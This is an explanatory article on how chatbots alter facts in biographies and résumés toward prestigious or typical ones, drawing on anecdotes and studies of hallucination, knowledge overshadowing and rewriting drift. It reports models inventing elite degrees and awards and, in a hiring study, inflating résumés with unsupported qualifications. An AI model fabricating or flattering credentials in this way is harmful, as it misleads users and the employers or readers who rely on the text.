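# How chatbots change facts about people toward the prestigious and the typical, and how to measure it

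## What it means for a chatbot to distort a description of a person

Chatbots such as ChatGPT write biographies, résumés and speaker introductions on request. They get some facts wrong, and people who looked themselves up noticed early on that the errors tended to be flattering. In 2023, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman had ChatGPT generate his biography repeatedly. It usually gave him a master's degree, most often from Harvard, and sometimes a doctorate from MIT. He has taught at both universities but holds only a bachelor's degree, and he came to think of such an error as an "upgrade". When friends tried the same thing, ChatGPT credited some with a MacArthur "genius grant" and several who teach computer science with a Nobel Prize, which does not exist for their subject.

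In *ChatGPT lies about me*, the business writer Josh Bernoff posted the 142-word answer he got to the question "Who is Josh Bernoff?" It listed an MBA from Harvard Business School and a BA in classics from Harvard College. Bernoff explained the next day, in *Why ChatGPT lies about me*, that he never attended Harvard. He took a degree in mathematics at Penn State and then entered the doctoral programme at MIT. The answer invented two elite degrees and left out MIT, the one elite university where he had studied. His co-author Charlene Li does hold an MBA and a bachelor's degree from Harvard, and the program may simply have attributed her degrees to him.

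Both stories are anecdotes about early versions of ChatGPT, which OpenAI has long since replaced. In both, ChatGPT wrote from memory, not from a text that gave the right degrees, so neither shows a chatbot altering a fact it had been given. Harrison Dupré's *When ChatGPT Writes Bios for People, They're Littered With Fabrications* collects more biographies from the same period, with a teaching post at Columbia, studies at MIT and a place on a Forbes "30 under 30" list. The biographies were mostly of her fellow journalists at Futurism. Writers have a good reason to publish funny biographies like these rather than a dull one with a wrong start date.

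The more worrying case is a chatbot that receives a correct biography and returns it with a more prestigious university. No large study appears to have isolated this case, so most of the evidence has to come from related tasks, and it matters a lot which task a result comes from.

### How a chatbot produces a description

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which may be a word or part of one. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

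The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large collection of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as an approximation of the distribution of that text. In post-training, developers adjust the model further, often to make its answers more accurate. The model's learned memory is what it has absorbed by the end of training. Facts about Josh Bernoff are stored in the same numbers as the general pattern of business writers' biographies, not in a separate record.

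The prompt, meaning everything the user types or pastes in, feeds into the same calculation. When a user pastes in a biography and asks for a better version, the university named in the output therefore depends on both the name in the prompt and the chatbot's learned memory of which names tend to appear in similar sentences. Without a pasted biography or a web search, it depends on learned memory alone.

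### Three tasks and two standards

Whether a changed fact counts as an error depends on what the user asked for. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, illustrate this with Sherlock Holmes. A model receives a passage that puts Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and when someone asks where he lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would mark that reply wrong because it contradicts the passage, but one who tests general knowledge would mark it right. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to state its "reference world", the facts that the output has to match, and which source takes priority when two of them conflict. Each atomic claim in the output (a statement small enough to mark by itself) is then marked true, false or unknown.

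For descriptions of people there are three tasks to keep apart.

**Rewriting a source text.** The user supplies a biography, a résumé or notes and asks for a new version that keeps the facts. The new version is judged on faithfulness, meaning its agreement with the source text. A true statement is still unfaithful if the source text doesn't support it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a machine summary of a BBC article about a London mayoral election. The summary correctly dated the election to 2016, but the article had not mentioned the year. The paper accepts such additions in a summary if they are correct, though the systems of the time rarely produced correct ones. When annotators checked summaries of 500 BBC articles, over 90% of the material with no basis in the article was wrong.

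A chatbot has less room to correct a person's biography than a news summary. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, includes an example in which a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and a model answers "Paris" when the user asks what the document says. The answer is true, but it is still a failure because the user asked about the document. A chatbot that "corrects" the university in someone's biography fails in the same way. The correction may be right, but unless the chatbot flags it, the user can't tell whether it is true or invented.

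When a chatbot describes a real person from memory, the user gives a name and perhaps an occupation, as Zuckerman and Bernoff did. There is no source text to compare the output with, so the standard is factuality, meaning agreement with the world. Bang and colleagues would separately test whether the output is consistent with the training data, since a model may accurately repeat something that is out of date. The chatbot's biography of Bernoff probably contains some outdated claims, as he traces a few of its statements about his marketing expertise to speaker biographies from around 2010. Under the factuality standard, outdated claims are errors because they are no longer true of the person described.

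**Inventing a person.** A user may ask for a persona, such as a fictional nurse or chief executive. Faithfulness applies only to what the prompt specifies, such as the persona's age or home town. Other details have no right answer, and the scheme of Liu and colleagues labels claims about them unknown. One invented surgeon with a Harvard degree is therefore not an error. If a model invents a thousand surgeons and half of them went to Harvard, that can show a bias toward Harvard, but only when the whole batch is compared with real surgeons or another stated baseline.

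Much of the literature uses one word, "hallucination", for failures of both standards; for example, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides hallucinations into a factuality type and a faithfulness type. A reported hallucination rate is therefore of little use here unless the reader knows which type it counts. Accuracy can also differ widely between tasks, even for a single user. In The Hill's *I asked an AI chatbot to tell me about myself*, a contributor recalls that a chatbot asked to revise a CV only moved some bullet points and made the text punchier, but described the same person wrongly from memory. One CV cannot establish that rewriting is safe, but the contrast is a reason not to apply an error rate from one task to the other.

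### Four kinds of change

Take an invented source text of two sentences:

> Ana Petrov studied geology at Portland State University and left a doctoral programme after two years. She maps landslides for the state of Oregon.

And a rewrite:

> Ana Petrov, a distinguished geologist, studied at Stanford University. She maps landslides for the state of Oregon and has won several awards for her work.

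Replacing Portland State with Stanford is a substitution, because it swaps one stated fact for another of the same kind. The awards are an addition, since there are none in the source text. Leaving out the abandoned doctorate is an omission. The word "distinguished" is a change of tone, because it describes the same career more favourably without adding any new event.

Substitutions and additions are easier to catch, because each puts a claim in the rewrite that a reader can check. Additions can be quite specific. ChatGPT wrote a résumé for Burton (2023), a reporter at Fortune, that included a 2018 George Polk Award, a 2020 Forbes listing and fluent Spanish. The two honours were false, regardless of what she had told the program about herself.

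Omissions are harder to judge than false claims. Under the definition that Liu and colleagues propose, an output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false, so a rewrite that only omits the abandoned doctorate doesn't count. Often that is the right result, because any shorter version has to leave something out. But a rewrite that cuts failures and modest jobs while keeping prizes can be misleading even if every sentence in it is accurate.

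Tone is harder still, because people disagree about whether a flattering adjective is a claim. Bernoff judged "well-known" to be false because 999 out of 1,000 business people would not know who he was, but another reader might have accepted it as politeness. His own count rose overnight, from 11 lies when he first posted the biography to 14 when he went through the same text line by line. An error count for a biography means little without a rule for splitting the text into claims.

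### Prestige and typicality

A substitution has a before and an after, so one can ask which way it went. The prestige shift is the signed difference in rank or status between the new fact and the fact it replaced. If *s* is a status score on which higher means more prestigious, then

prestige shift = *s*(fact in the output) − *s*(fact it replaced).

Suppose a ranking gives Stanford 95 points and Portland State 40. Replacing Portland State with Stanford in Petrov's description is then a shift of +55, and the reverse swap is a shift of −55. We can't calculate a shift for an added fact because it doesn't replace anything.

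The sign can depend on the ranking. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, with no web search. GPT-4o placed the doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he did in fact earn it. DeepSeek's R1 moved it to Harvard and Meta's Llama 4 Scout to MIT, and none of the three had the right title or year. By general fame both moves look like upgrades. By the usual rankings of computer science departments, Carnegie Mellon stands about level with MIT and above Harvard, so the move to Harvard would be a step down. Some substitutions barely move on any scale. Scott Nover, host of a podcast at Quartz, found that early ChatGPT had sent him to American University when he had gone to George Washington University, in the same city. (It also gave him a National Press Club award that he never won.)

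Typicality, unlike prestige, is how common a fact is among descriptions of similar people. A single change can increase one and reduce the other. If a chatbot replaces a small elite college with a large state university, the description becomes less prestigious but more typical, since far more people hold degrees from the large university. Researchers who scored only prestige would count this as a downgrade and might conclude that the chatbot tends to understate people's credentials, when it had only substituted a more familiar name.

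An invented Harvard degree cannot by itself show whether a chatbot favors the prestigious or the typical, because Harvard is both prestigious and very common in online biographies. Zuckerman explains the upgrades he found largely by typicality. People who have biographies online tend to be impressive, so an average online biography is an impressive one. The other errors in his small experiment fit that account well. The chatbot gave nearly all his friends a spouse and two children, including the single ones. It also gave a few an untimely death, which is not an upgrade and which he attributes to the number of biographies that are obituaries. The Nobel Prizes for computer scientists fit less well, since real biographies of computer scientists hardly ever contain one. A handful of friends is too small a sample to settle whether the chatbot favors the prestigious or the typical.

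### Random error and directional bias

Some errors have no direction. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times in May 2025 and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. Daniel Russell, a computer scientist, asked GPT-4 for a 500-word biography of himself and judged it about half correct. When he asked again for a biography with accurate facts and citations, many of the stated facts changed and the result was no better. Zuckerman, by contrast, got the same errors repeatedly.

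Repetition is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. A model that wrongly associates something with one name may repeat the mistake a hundred times, but that is still one error about one person. The details of an error can also change while its direction stays the same. In a comment on Bernoff's analysis, the public relations executive Gerard Corbett reported that ChatGPT said he had died in January 2021, apologised when he objected, and on a later attempt said he had died in 2014.

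Directional bias means that errors lean one way more than a stated comparison model of undirected error predicts. The comparison model is needed because undirected error can lean too. For example, a chatbot with no preference for prestige could, whenever it gets someone's highest degree wrong, pick at random between the two wrong options among bachelor's, master's and doctorate. Every error about a person with a bachelor's degree, such as Zuckerman, would then be an upgrade, and every error about a person with a doctorate would be a downgrade. Errors would split evenly only for people with master's degrees. A collection of biographies in which most people hold bachelor's degrees would therefore show a strong upward lean by chance alone, and a collection of professors would show a downward one. If nine in ten errors about people with master's degrees were upgrades to doctorates, this kind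 of chance would no longer explain the lean.

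## Why a model replaces an unusual fact with a familiar or prestigious one

Five causes seem plausible. Online biographies may over-represent successful people. Common facts may displace rare ones in what a model learns, and what it has learned may then interfere with its use of the source text. Preference training, which tunes a model on human ratings, may reward familiar wording. Finally, a model can treat a request to "improve" a text as permission to flatter.

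Experiments support the crowding-out, the competition with the source text and the reward for familiar wording, but none measured how often a model changes the university in a biography it rewrites. The skew of web biographies and the effect of the word "improve" are still mostly conjecture. More than one cause could affect the same sentence.

### The biographies that models learn from

Zuckerman's suggestion that online biographies favour the successful is plausible, because publishers and conference organisers post biographies to impress, and people with little to boast about rarely have one. A model trained on these biographies would give elite universities a higher probability than their share of graduates justifies, even if every biography were true.

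No study appears to have measured this. One could count how often each university appears in biographies in an open training corpus and compare those counts with each university's number of graduates.

Missing training data is a less likely explanation. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) asked older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college. The right answer was always no. When a model wrongly named a senator, that senator's true education was often in the pretraining data. Because the question supplied the wrong college, these errors don't show whether models favor prestigious colleges, but they do show that a model can get a person's education wrong after training on text that has it right.

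### Frequent facts crowd out rare ones

A prompt often contains several conditions, such as *female* and *AI scientist*. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, use the term knowledge overshadowing for cases where one condition drowns out another, so that the answer is roughly what it would have been without the weaker condition. If A is the dominant condition and B the overshadowed one,

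p(answer | A and B) ≈ p(answer | A).

Olmo-7B is an open model with a searchable training corpus. When it was asked for outstanding female AI scientists, its answers included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are both men. The corpus had 431 matching mentions for men and none for women.

To test whether the imbalance caused the error rather than just accompanying it, the team fine-tuned (further trained) five models on made-up facts, with one kind of fact outnumbering another by between 10 and 100 to 1. On questions about where an event happened, Llama-2-7B wrongly gave the common answer in place of the rare one at a rate of 51% when the imbalance was 10 to 1, and 74% when it was 100 to 1. Pythia-410M, a much smaller model, went from 30% to 60%. The rare facts were in the training data in every case.

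A year later Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, gave the effect a formula. Suppose the training text describes 100 geologists who studied at Oxford and one who studied at Hull, a less famous university in the north of England, and the sentences differ only in the name and the university. The recall rate, RR, is the probability that the model answers "Oxford" when someone asks about an Oxford geologist. The hallucination rate, HR, is the probability that it answers "Oxford" about the Hull geologist. The relative hallucination rate is

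R = HR / RR.

If RR is 80% and HR is 60%, R is 0.75. When R is 1, the geologist's name makes no difference to how often the model answers "Oxford".

Three quantities raise R in their experiments:

- **Relative popularity, P**, is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones. Here it is 100.
- **Relative length, L**, compares the whole question with the part that sets the rare case apart: L = (shared tokens + distinguishing tokens) / distinguishing tokens. If a question has 18 shared tokens and a two-token name, L is 10.
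- **Model size, S**, is the number of adjustable numbers (parameters) in the model.

For popularity, the law is R = α log(P / P_c), where α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. Every doubling of popularity therefore adds the same amount to R. The formulas for length and size have the same form. R can't keep growing this way, because HR is a probability and can't exceed 100%. In the 2024 experiments with artificial data, Llama-2-7B's HR had already reached 100% at an imbalance of 100 to 1.

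The team obtained the law by training models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, varying one of the three quantities at a time. They then used the fitted lines to predict the hallucination rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary language. The predictions were off by an average of 8% of the actual rate.

Random tokens have no prestige, so the effect in these experiments comes from frequency alone. Overshadowing can therefore explain errors toward the typical, but it can explain errors toward the prestigious only when the prestigious name is also the common one.

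It is unclear how well the law applies to current chatbots. The largest model in the controlled training had 13 billion parameters, and the researchers had no access to the training data of commercial models. They also acknowledge that nobody can measure precisely how popular a fact is in a large body of natural text.

### Learned memory against the source text

When a model rewrites a text, the prompt contains the right university, so the model doesn't have to recall it. The question is how often the model still follows what it learned in training instead of the prompt.

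Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested this with prompts that state a falsehood, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask about it. Across 31 open models, the answer was the memorised capital rather than the one in the prompt 30% of the time on average. The figure was 58% for the official languages of countries and 7% for the founders of companies, partly because the smaller models had never memorised the founders. Larger models relied on memory more. In 17 of the 31, answers also came from memory clearly more often for countries with common names, but this pattern disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. One explanation Fouilhé and colleagues offer is that models with enough training data store even rare facts firmly.

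In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with the opening of a sentence, "Of course, the capital of Poland is", changed reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points. Replacing the one-line falsehood with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it made every model follow the prompt more often. Most biographies mention a university once and don't elaborate, so even a long one probably doesn't offer the same protection.

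Newer commercial models follow the prompt more reliably. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and put a sentence with a wrong answer before each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%, which counts as success if the standard is faithfulness to the prompt.

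The model followed the new sentence less often when it had already answered from memory earlier in the conversation. Claude then followed it 85.1% of the time, and only 71.7% for the most popular subjects. A similar conflict may arise when a user asks a chatbot who someone is and then pastes in that person's biography for a rewrite. Instructions had the largest effect. All five models followed the document every time when told to use only that, but between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. People who ask for a better biography usually give neither instruction.

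In these experiments, the model gives a single fact, whereas in a rewrite it produces a page of new prose. The experiments also use prompts that contradict a specific fact the model learned in training, such as the name of a film's director. A model hasn't learned where most private people studied, only a pattern for people like them. Neither study tests how strongly such a pattern competes with a fact stated in the prompt.

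Models may be especially likely to replace unusual facts. In a 2021 study, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models ignored the changed passage about 47% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the rest of the passage, which still fitted the original name. If that is right, a model could also ignore a true but surprising fact that doesn't fit the text around it, such as a degree from Hull in the biography of someone who otherwise sounds like a typical Oxford graduate. Nobody seems to have tested this with biographies.

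A model can also change a fact by misreading the source, without drawing on its memory. Ravichander and colleagues attribute 83% of the errors in their summarisation task to misreading and 17% to facts from outside the source. A model that gives one person the degree of someone else in the same text has misread it, even if the new degree is more impressive.

### A toy example: Hull and Oxford

The numbers in this example are invented. A source text says that a historian has a degree from Hull. When the model reaches the name of the university in its rewrite, assume that only Hull and Oxford are possible. The source text favours Hull by 500 to 1. Learned memory of similar biographies favours Oxford by 20 to 1. If the two influences combine the way independent pieces of evidence do, their odds multiply, which here means dividing one by the other:

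500 / 20 = 25 to 1 in favour of Hull.

Oxford then appears in 1 of 26 rewrites, or about 4%.

Now suppose that the model paraphrases heavily instead of copying the sentence, and that this weakens the source's pull to 50 to 1. Such weakening is plausible. A rewrite that turns "has a history degree from" into "read history at" has started a phrase that, in British biographies, probably continues with Oxford quite often. The odds become

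50 / 20 = 2.5 to 1 in favour of Hull,

and Oxford appears in 1 of 3.5 rewrites, or about 29%. Learned memory is no stronger than before.

| Source text gives | Pull of the source | Pull of learned memory | Wrong university appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 500 to 1 for Hull | 20 to 1 for Oxford | about 4% |
| Hull | 50 to 1 for Hull | 20 to 1 for Oxford | about 29% |
| Oxford | 500 to 1 for Oxford | 20 to 1 for Oxford | about 0.01% |

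The last row shows the reverse case, in which the historian really went to Oxford. Source and memory agree, so the odds of the model writing Oxford rather than Hull are 10,000 to 1. Errors toward Oxford are therefore nearly 400 times as common as errors toward Hull, although the calculation has no term for prestige. The 20 to 1 odds could come from Oxford's reputation or just from the number of biographies that mention it, and the output would look the same.

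The result also depends on how the program picks its words. If it always took the most probable name, it would write Hull in all the Hull rewrites, since Hull is more probable at both 25 to 1 and 2.5 to 1. It would switch to Oxford only once the source's pull fell below 20 to 1, and would then write Oxford every time. A real model doesn't keep two separate tallies that one can divide, and no study has measured these odds for a biography.

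### The fluent-memory study

*It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, a small July 2026 study by the blogger shubhamg, shows that a model can replace a correct version of a story in its prompt with a familiar one. The study began when shubhamg asked Claude Opus 4.8 about an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld* in which Jerry takes a lie-detector test because he won't admit to watching the soap opera *Melrose Place*. His friend George, the show's habitual liar, only gives him advice. The question correctly described Jerry as the embarrassed fan, but the model replied that it was George.

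The author wrote down predictions and a list of questions before collecting data, then queried the models through their API, with web search turned off for the memory tests. The author tested each fact in three ways: with a neutral question, a message that assumed the true version, and a message that assumed the tempting false version. For the *Seinfeld* scene, the message that assumed the true version was the author's original message, including its typing errors. The author discarded an automatic grader because it had produced false findings, and had the answers read instead.

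Opus 4.8 wrongly corrected the user in 19 of 30 trials, its successor Opus 5 in 2 of 30, and Fable 5 in none. When the question was direct and tidy, Opus 4.8 gave only one wrong answer in 180, so it did have the fact in memory. shubhamg concludes that models defend the most "fluent" version of a memory, the one that people have retold most often or that best fits a character's reputation.

Some answers rewrote the whole scene to suit the new lead. In the original exchange, Opus 4.8 gave George a police-officer girlfriend called Gwen and gave George's best-known line to Jerry. If a biography changed in the same way, other details would change to match the new university, leaving no contradiction for a reader to notice.

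The same study also contains much counter-evidence. No model swapped roles, such as accuser and accused, in five questions about real people designed to cause that error, or in three more real-person questions from a broader test. The models also made no errors on five well-established facts despite messy phrasing, and only one of 15 new questions about fiction produced a clear failure. shubhamg suggests that records of real events keep repeating the true version, so the familiar version is usually the right one. This would protect famous people more than private ones. For obscure real events, the models sometimes made up people's names from fragments of real names.

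With real people, the models more often cast doubt on a true statement. They plainly stated a documented finding about the sinking of the *Empress of Ireland* when asked, but disputed it in all five trials when the user asserted it. In a rewrite, such doubt might turn "won" into "reportedly won", which changes the tone without replacing the fact.

Most of the effect comes from one sitcom scene, and each condition had 30 trials. All the systematic tests used Claude models, and other Claude models did most of the grading, with spot checks by the author. The study tests the model's recall against a user's passing remark. A person who pastes in a biography and asks for a new version gives the model much more to copy from, so the 19 in 30 can't be used to estimate how often rewrites go wrong.

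### Preference training may reward familiar wording

During post-training, developers often have people rate or compare a model's answers, and then adjust the model to produce answers that would score well. If raters like familiar text, the model will drift toward it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They express the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

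r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise.

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model (before post-training) gives that answer. A positive α means that raters favor more probable answers even when they are no better.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a public set of answers with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that were rated equally correct, the answer a base model found more probable tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both ±0.07.

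The next step is mathematical. Preference training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for straying from the base model. With that penalty, the best possible trained model produces each answer with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Since γ is above 1 whenever α is positive, training strengthens the base model's existing preferences. When several answers are equally good, the trained model favours the most typical one.

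This explanation fits invented people well. Suppose a user asks for a fictional historian, and the base model is 20 times as likely to choose Oxford as Hull. Either university is acceptable, so r_true is the same for both. If γ is 2, the odds in favour of Oxford rise to 20², or 400 to 1, and Hull's share of the answers that name either university falls from about 5% to 0.25%.

For a rewrite, the formula predicts the opposite. π_ref is the probability given the whole prompt, including the source text, which favoured Hull by 25 to 1 in the toy example. Squaring the probabilities raises those odds to 625 to 1 and cuts Oxford's share from 4% to under 0.2%. On this theory, preference training makes a rewrite more faithful as long as the base model was already more likely to copy the fact than to change it. Training would make the rewrite less faithful if the base model favoured Oxford despite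 the source, or if raters rewarded an impressive university without comparing the rewrite with the original. Neither possibility has been tested, so although there is good evidence of typicality bias in ratings, the claim that it causes changed credentials is only a conjecture.

Some of the repetition in chatbots' output must come from pretraining, not preference training. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, found that Mistral-7B-Instruct, when asked for a random first name, chose Avery 40 times as often as the name occurs in the US population. But GPT-2, which had no preference training, also favored some numbers heavily when it completed a sentence about the roll of a 20-sided die.

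The examples used in post-training also matter. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares versions of the open model Olmo 3 and finds that the same training method reduces variety by different amounts depending on the data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one stock story, about a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in a model's post-training data. A few thousand sample biographies full of elite degrees could conceivably have a similar effect. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some trained models produce more variety than the human text they should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

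### What "improve" permits

"Improve this biography" could mean writing better sentences or making the person more impressive. A human editor would normally assume the user wants better sentences.

In the closest experiment, Takano (2026), *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 improve ten fictional résumés for particular job advertisements. The ordinary prompt neither encouraged nor forbade invention. Adding strict rules against unsupported claims and against upgrading what the résumé said cut the average number of unsupported or altered claims per résumé from 6.80 to 0.92. A large part of the problem therefore depends on what the user asks for, and a model's memory alone can't explain it.

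Both prompts asked for an improvement, however, so comparing them can't show the effect of that word. Testing it would require giving a model the same source texts with separate instructions to proofread, paraphrase and improve them, then counting the credentials that changed under each instruction.

The advertisements also influenced the outputs. Each asked for something plausible that the résumé lacked, such as a certificate or experience in a neighbouring field. Under the ordinary prompt, about 47% of the measured outputs implied that the candidate had it, compared with 5% under the strict rules. A biography tailored to a prize committee or a conference could be influenced in the same way. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) describes a different error, in which a rewrite adds LangChain, a programming tool released in late 2022, to a software job from 2018. That looks more like learned memory,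 because the tool is typical of such résumés now.

Takano also had an LLM judge score how well each résumé suited the job, without regard to accuracy. Résumés from the ordinary prompt averaged 4.88 out of 5 and those from the strict prompt 4.55. Takano attributes part of the gap to invented qualifications. If developers trained a model on scores like these, they would reward it for making candidates look better than they are. Whether any developer has done so is not public.

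## What changes when a model rewrites a text it has been given

Researchers have tested how models rewrite student essays, personal stories, work documents and résumés. In each case the models changed more than the prompt asked for. Most of the measured changes were shifts in style, added claims or lost content. The studies recorded few swaps of one named institution for another, partly because almost nobody has looked for them.

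### Student essays

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares human and machine rewriting, though it uses essays rather than biographies. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so each draft has both human and machine revisions.

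To compare the revisions, the team used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each revision can then be drawn as an arrow from the draft to the new version. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' were long and nearly all pointed the same way, even though the models came from three different companies. The models' arrows ended in a region of the plot that contained no human drafts or revisions. GPT-5 mini moved the essays furthest and Claude Haiku least.

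The shared direction of the arrows matters more here than their length, because large random changes would mostly cancel out across thousands of users, while changes in the same direction add up. The plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, which can make movements look more alike than they are, but simple word counts also suggest a shared direction. When the prompt asked for a general revision, the models used 57–90% more adjectives than the drafts and 40–60% fewer pronouns, whereas the students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. Positive words became 37–54% more common and negative words 24–38% more common, so the prose became more emotional in general, not just more flattering.

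The team also tried narrower instructions, telling the model to make only "minimal" edits, meaning necessary corrections, or to fix grammar without changing the content. The essays still changed a lot under both. With the minimal instruction, adjectives rose by 40–87% and pronouns fell by 31–56%, which is not much better than with the general instruction.

In one grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed a student's claim about self-driving cars. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for them. Haiku changed the claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The new sentence is grammatical, but its reasoning makes little sense.

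The models received the experts' comments along with the instruction, and the two could conflict, for example when a model was told to fix only the grammar but was also given a note about weak evidence. The comments are unlikely to be the main cause of the changes, though, because the changes in emotional language were even larger when the team left the comments out.

We can't tell from these measurements how many facts changed. In one general revision, GPT-5 mini kept the fatal accident in Arizona and the self-driving Uber that caused it, but reduced the student's four objections to self-driving cars to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs regulation. In the terms used for biographies, this is an omission and a change of tone, but not a substitution.

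### Keeping the author's voice

Personal stories are closer to biographies, since they report events in a real life. For *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 of them in March 2026. The stories averaged 244 words and came from sources such as oral histories and Reddit. Each model rewrote every story under three prompts, which asked it to improve the story while preserving its meaning, to simply rewrite it, or to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

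Van Nuenen tracked 13 measures of style, and under the "improve" prompt all three models shifted each measure in the same direction. Contractions and first-person pronouns became rarer, words became longer, and vocabulary became more varied. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

Asking the model to "improve" a text rather than "rewrite" it made little difference to the size of the changes. Van Nuenen expressed each change as an effect size, the average change divided by the spread of the values. The mean effect size was 1.11 for "improve" and 1.16 for "rewrite". The comparison is imperfect because only the "improve" prompt also told the model to preserve the meaning. Still, it suggests that users can't avoid the extra polish just by dropping the word "improve". The results don't show whether the word affects credentials, because none of the 13 measures counts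 facts.

Asking for the author's voice reduced the mean effect by 32%, to 0.76. The increases in emotional words and in word length shrank by about 55%, but the losses of first-person pronouns and of function words, such as "the" and "of", shrank by only 10–15%. Van Nuenen offers one possible reading, that the request curbed what the models add better than what they remove. The data don't fit this perfectly. For example, the models almost stopped removing contractions. If the pattern holds for biographies, a request to stay close to the original would curb invented praise but might not stop a model from dropping an unusual detail, such as an abandoned doctorate.

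Asking the model to keep the author's voice could also backfire. One author wrote plainly about checking on a stranger who seemed unhappy online. Claude, given this instruction, added "Something inside me shifted" and reflections on a deep need to see other people doing well.

Some of the changes look more like a pull toward the typical than toward the impressive. The rewrites removed many contractions from transcribed speech but added a few to written recollections that were already formal, which a pull toward grander prose would not do. GPT-2, an older language model, also predicted the rewrites more easily than the originals.

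One of the oral histories reads much like a biography. The speaker is both chief financial officer and chief actuary of the Geisman Health Plan. When told only to rewrite the text, Gemini kept both titles and the employer but changed "some unique skills" to "a highly specialized and unique skill set". One example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a model can inflate the wording of a text without changing the job titles or employer.

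Van Nuenen concludes that rewriting mainly changes a story's form rather than its content, while Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that it changes the meaning. Both used MiniLM, a small embedding model. Van Nuenen measured how close each rewrite stayed to its original and found average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for unrelated texts. Abdulhai and colleagues looked mostly at the direction in which the essays moved in the embedding space. The two results are compatible, because a text can stay close to its original and still drift in the same direction as every other text. Neither measure is much use for detecting a changed university. Replacing Portland State with Stanford in a 244-word story would probably barely affect its similarity score.

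### Errors over a chain of edits

People often ask a chatbot for a shorter version of a biography, then a third-person one, then one for a conference. Each request starts from the previous output, so an early error can remain in every later version.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested chains of this kind, though not with biographies. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, including accounting, genealogy and music notation. Every editing task comes with a second task that undoes it. For example, a model might split a charity's ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back into one ledger sorted by date. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers can score the result without writing a reference answer. They tested 19 models on ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits.

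By the end, the documents had lost about half their content on average across all the models. With the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, they lost 19%, 27% and 28.5%, an average of about 25%. These figures are drops in a similarity score that uses a different formula for each field, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that one fact in four was false.

A single rewrite of a short biography is much closer to the start of such a chain than to the end, and the same three models had lost only 3–6% after the first two edits. The loss is also smaller for shorter documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 still scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens, which is longer than most biographies, but only 60% on documents of 10,000 tokens.

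About 80% of the total loss came from a few round trips that each lost at least 10 points, while many others were nearly perfect. At least one such failure occurred in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains and 55% of GPT-5.4's. A user who finds the first few rewrites accurate therefore has little assurance that the next one will be.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly corrupted it, keeping an item but introducing an error into it. Corruption is more worrying in a biography, because a wrong degree looks like any other line, while a missing one leaves a gap that the person described may notice.

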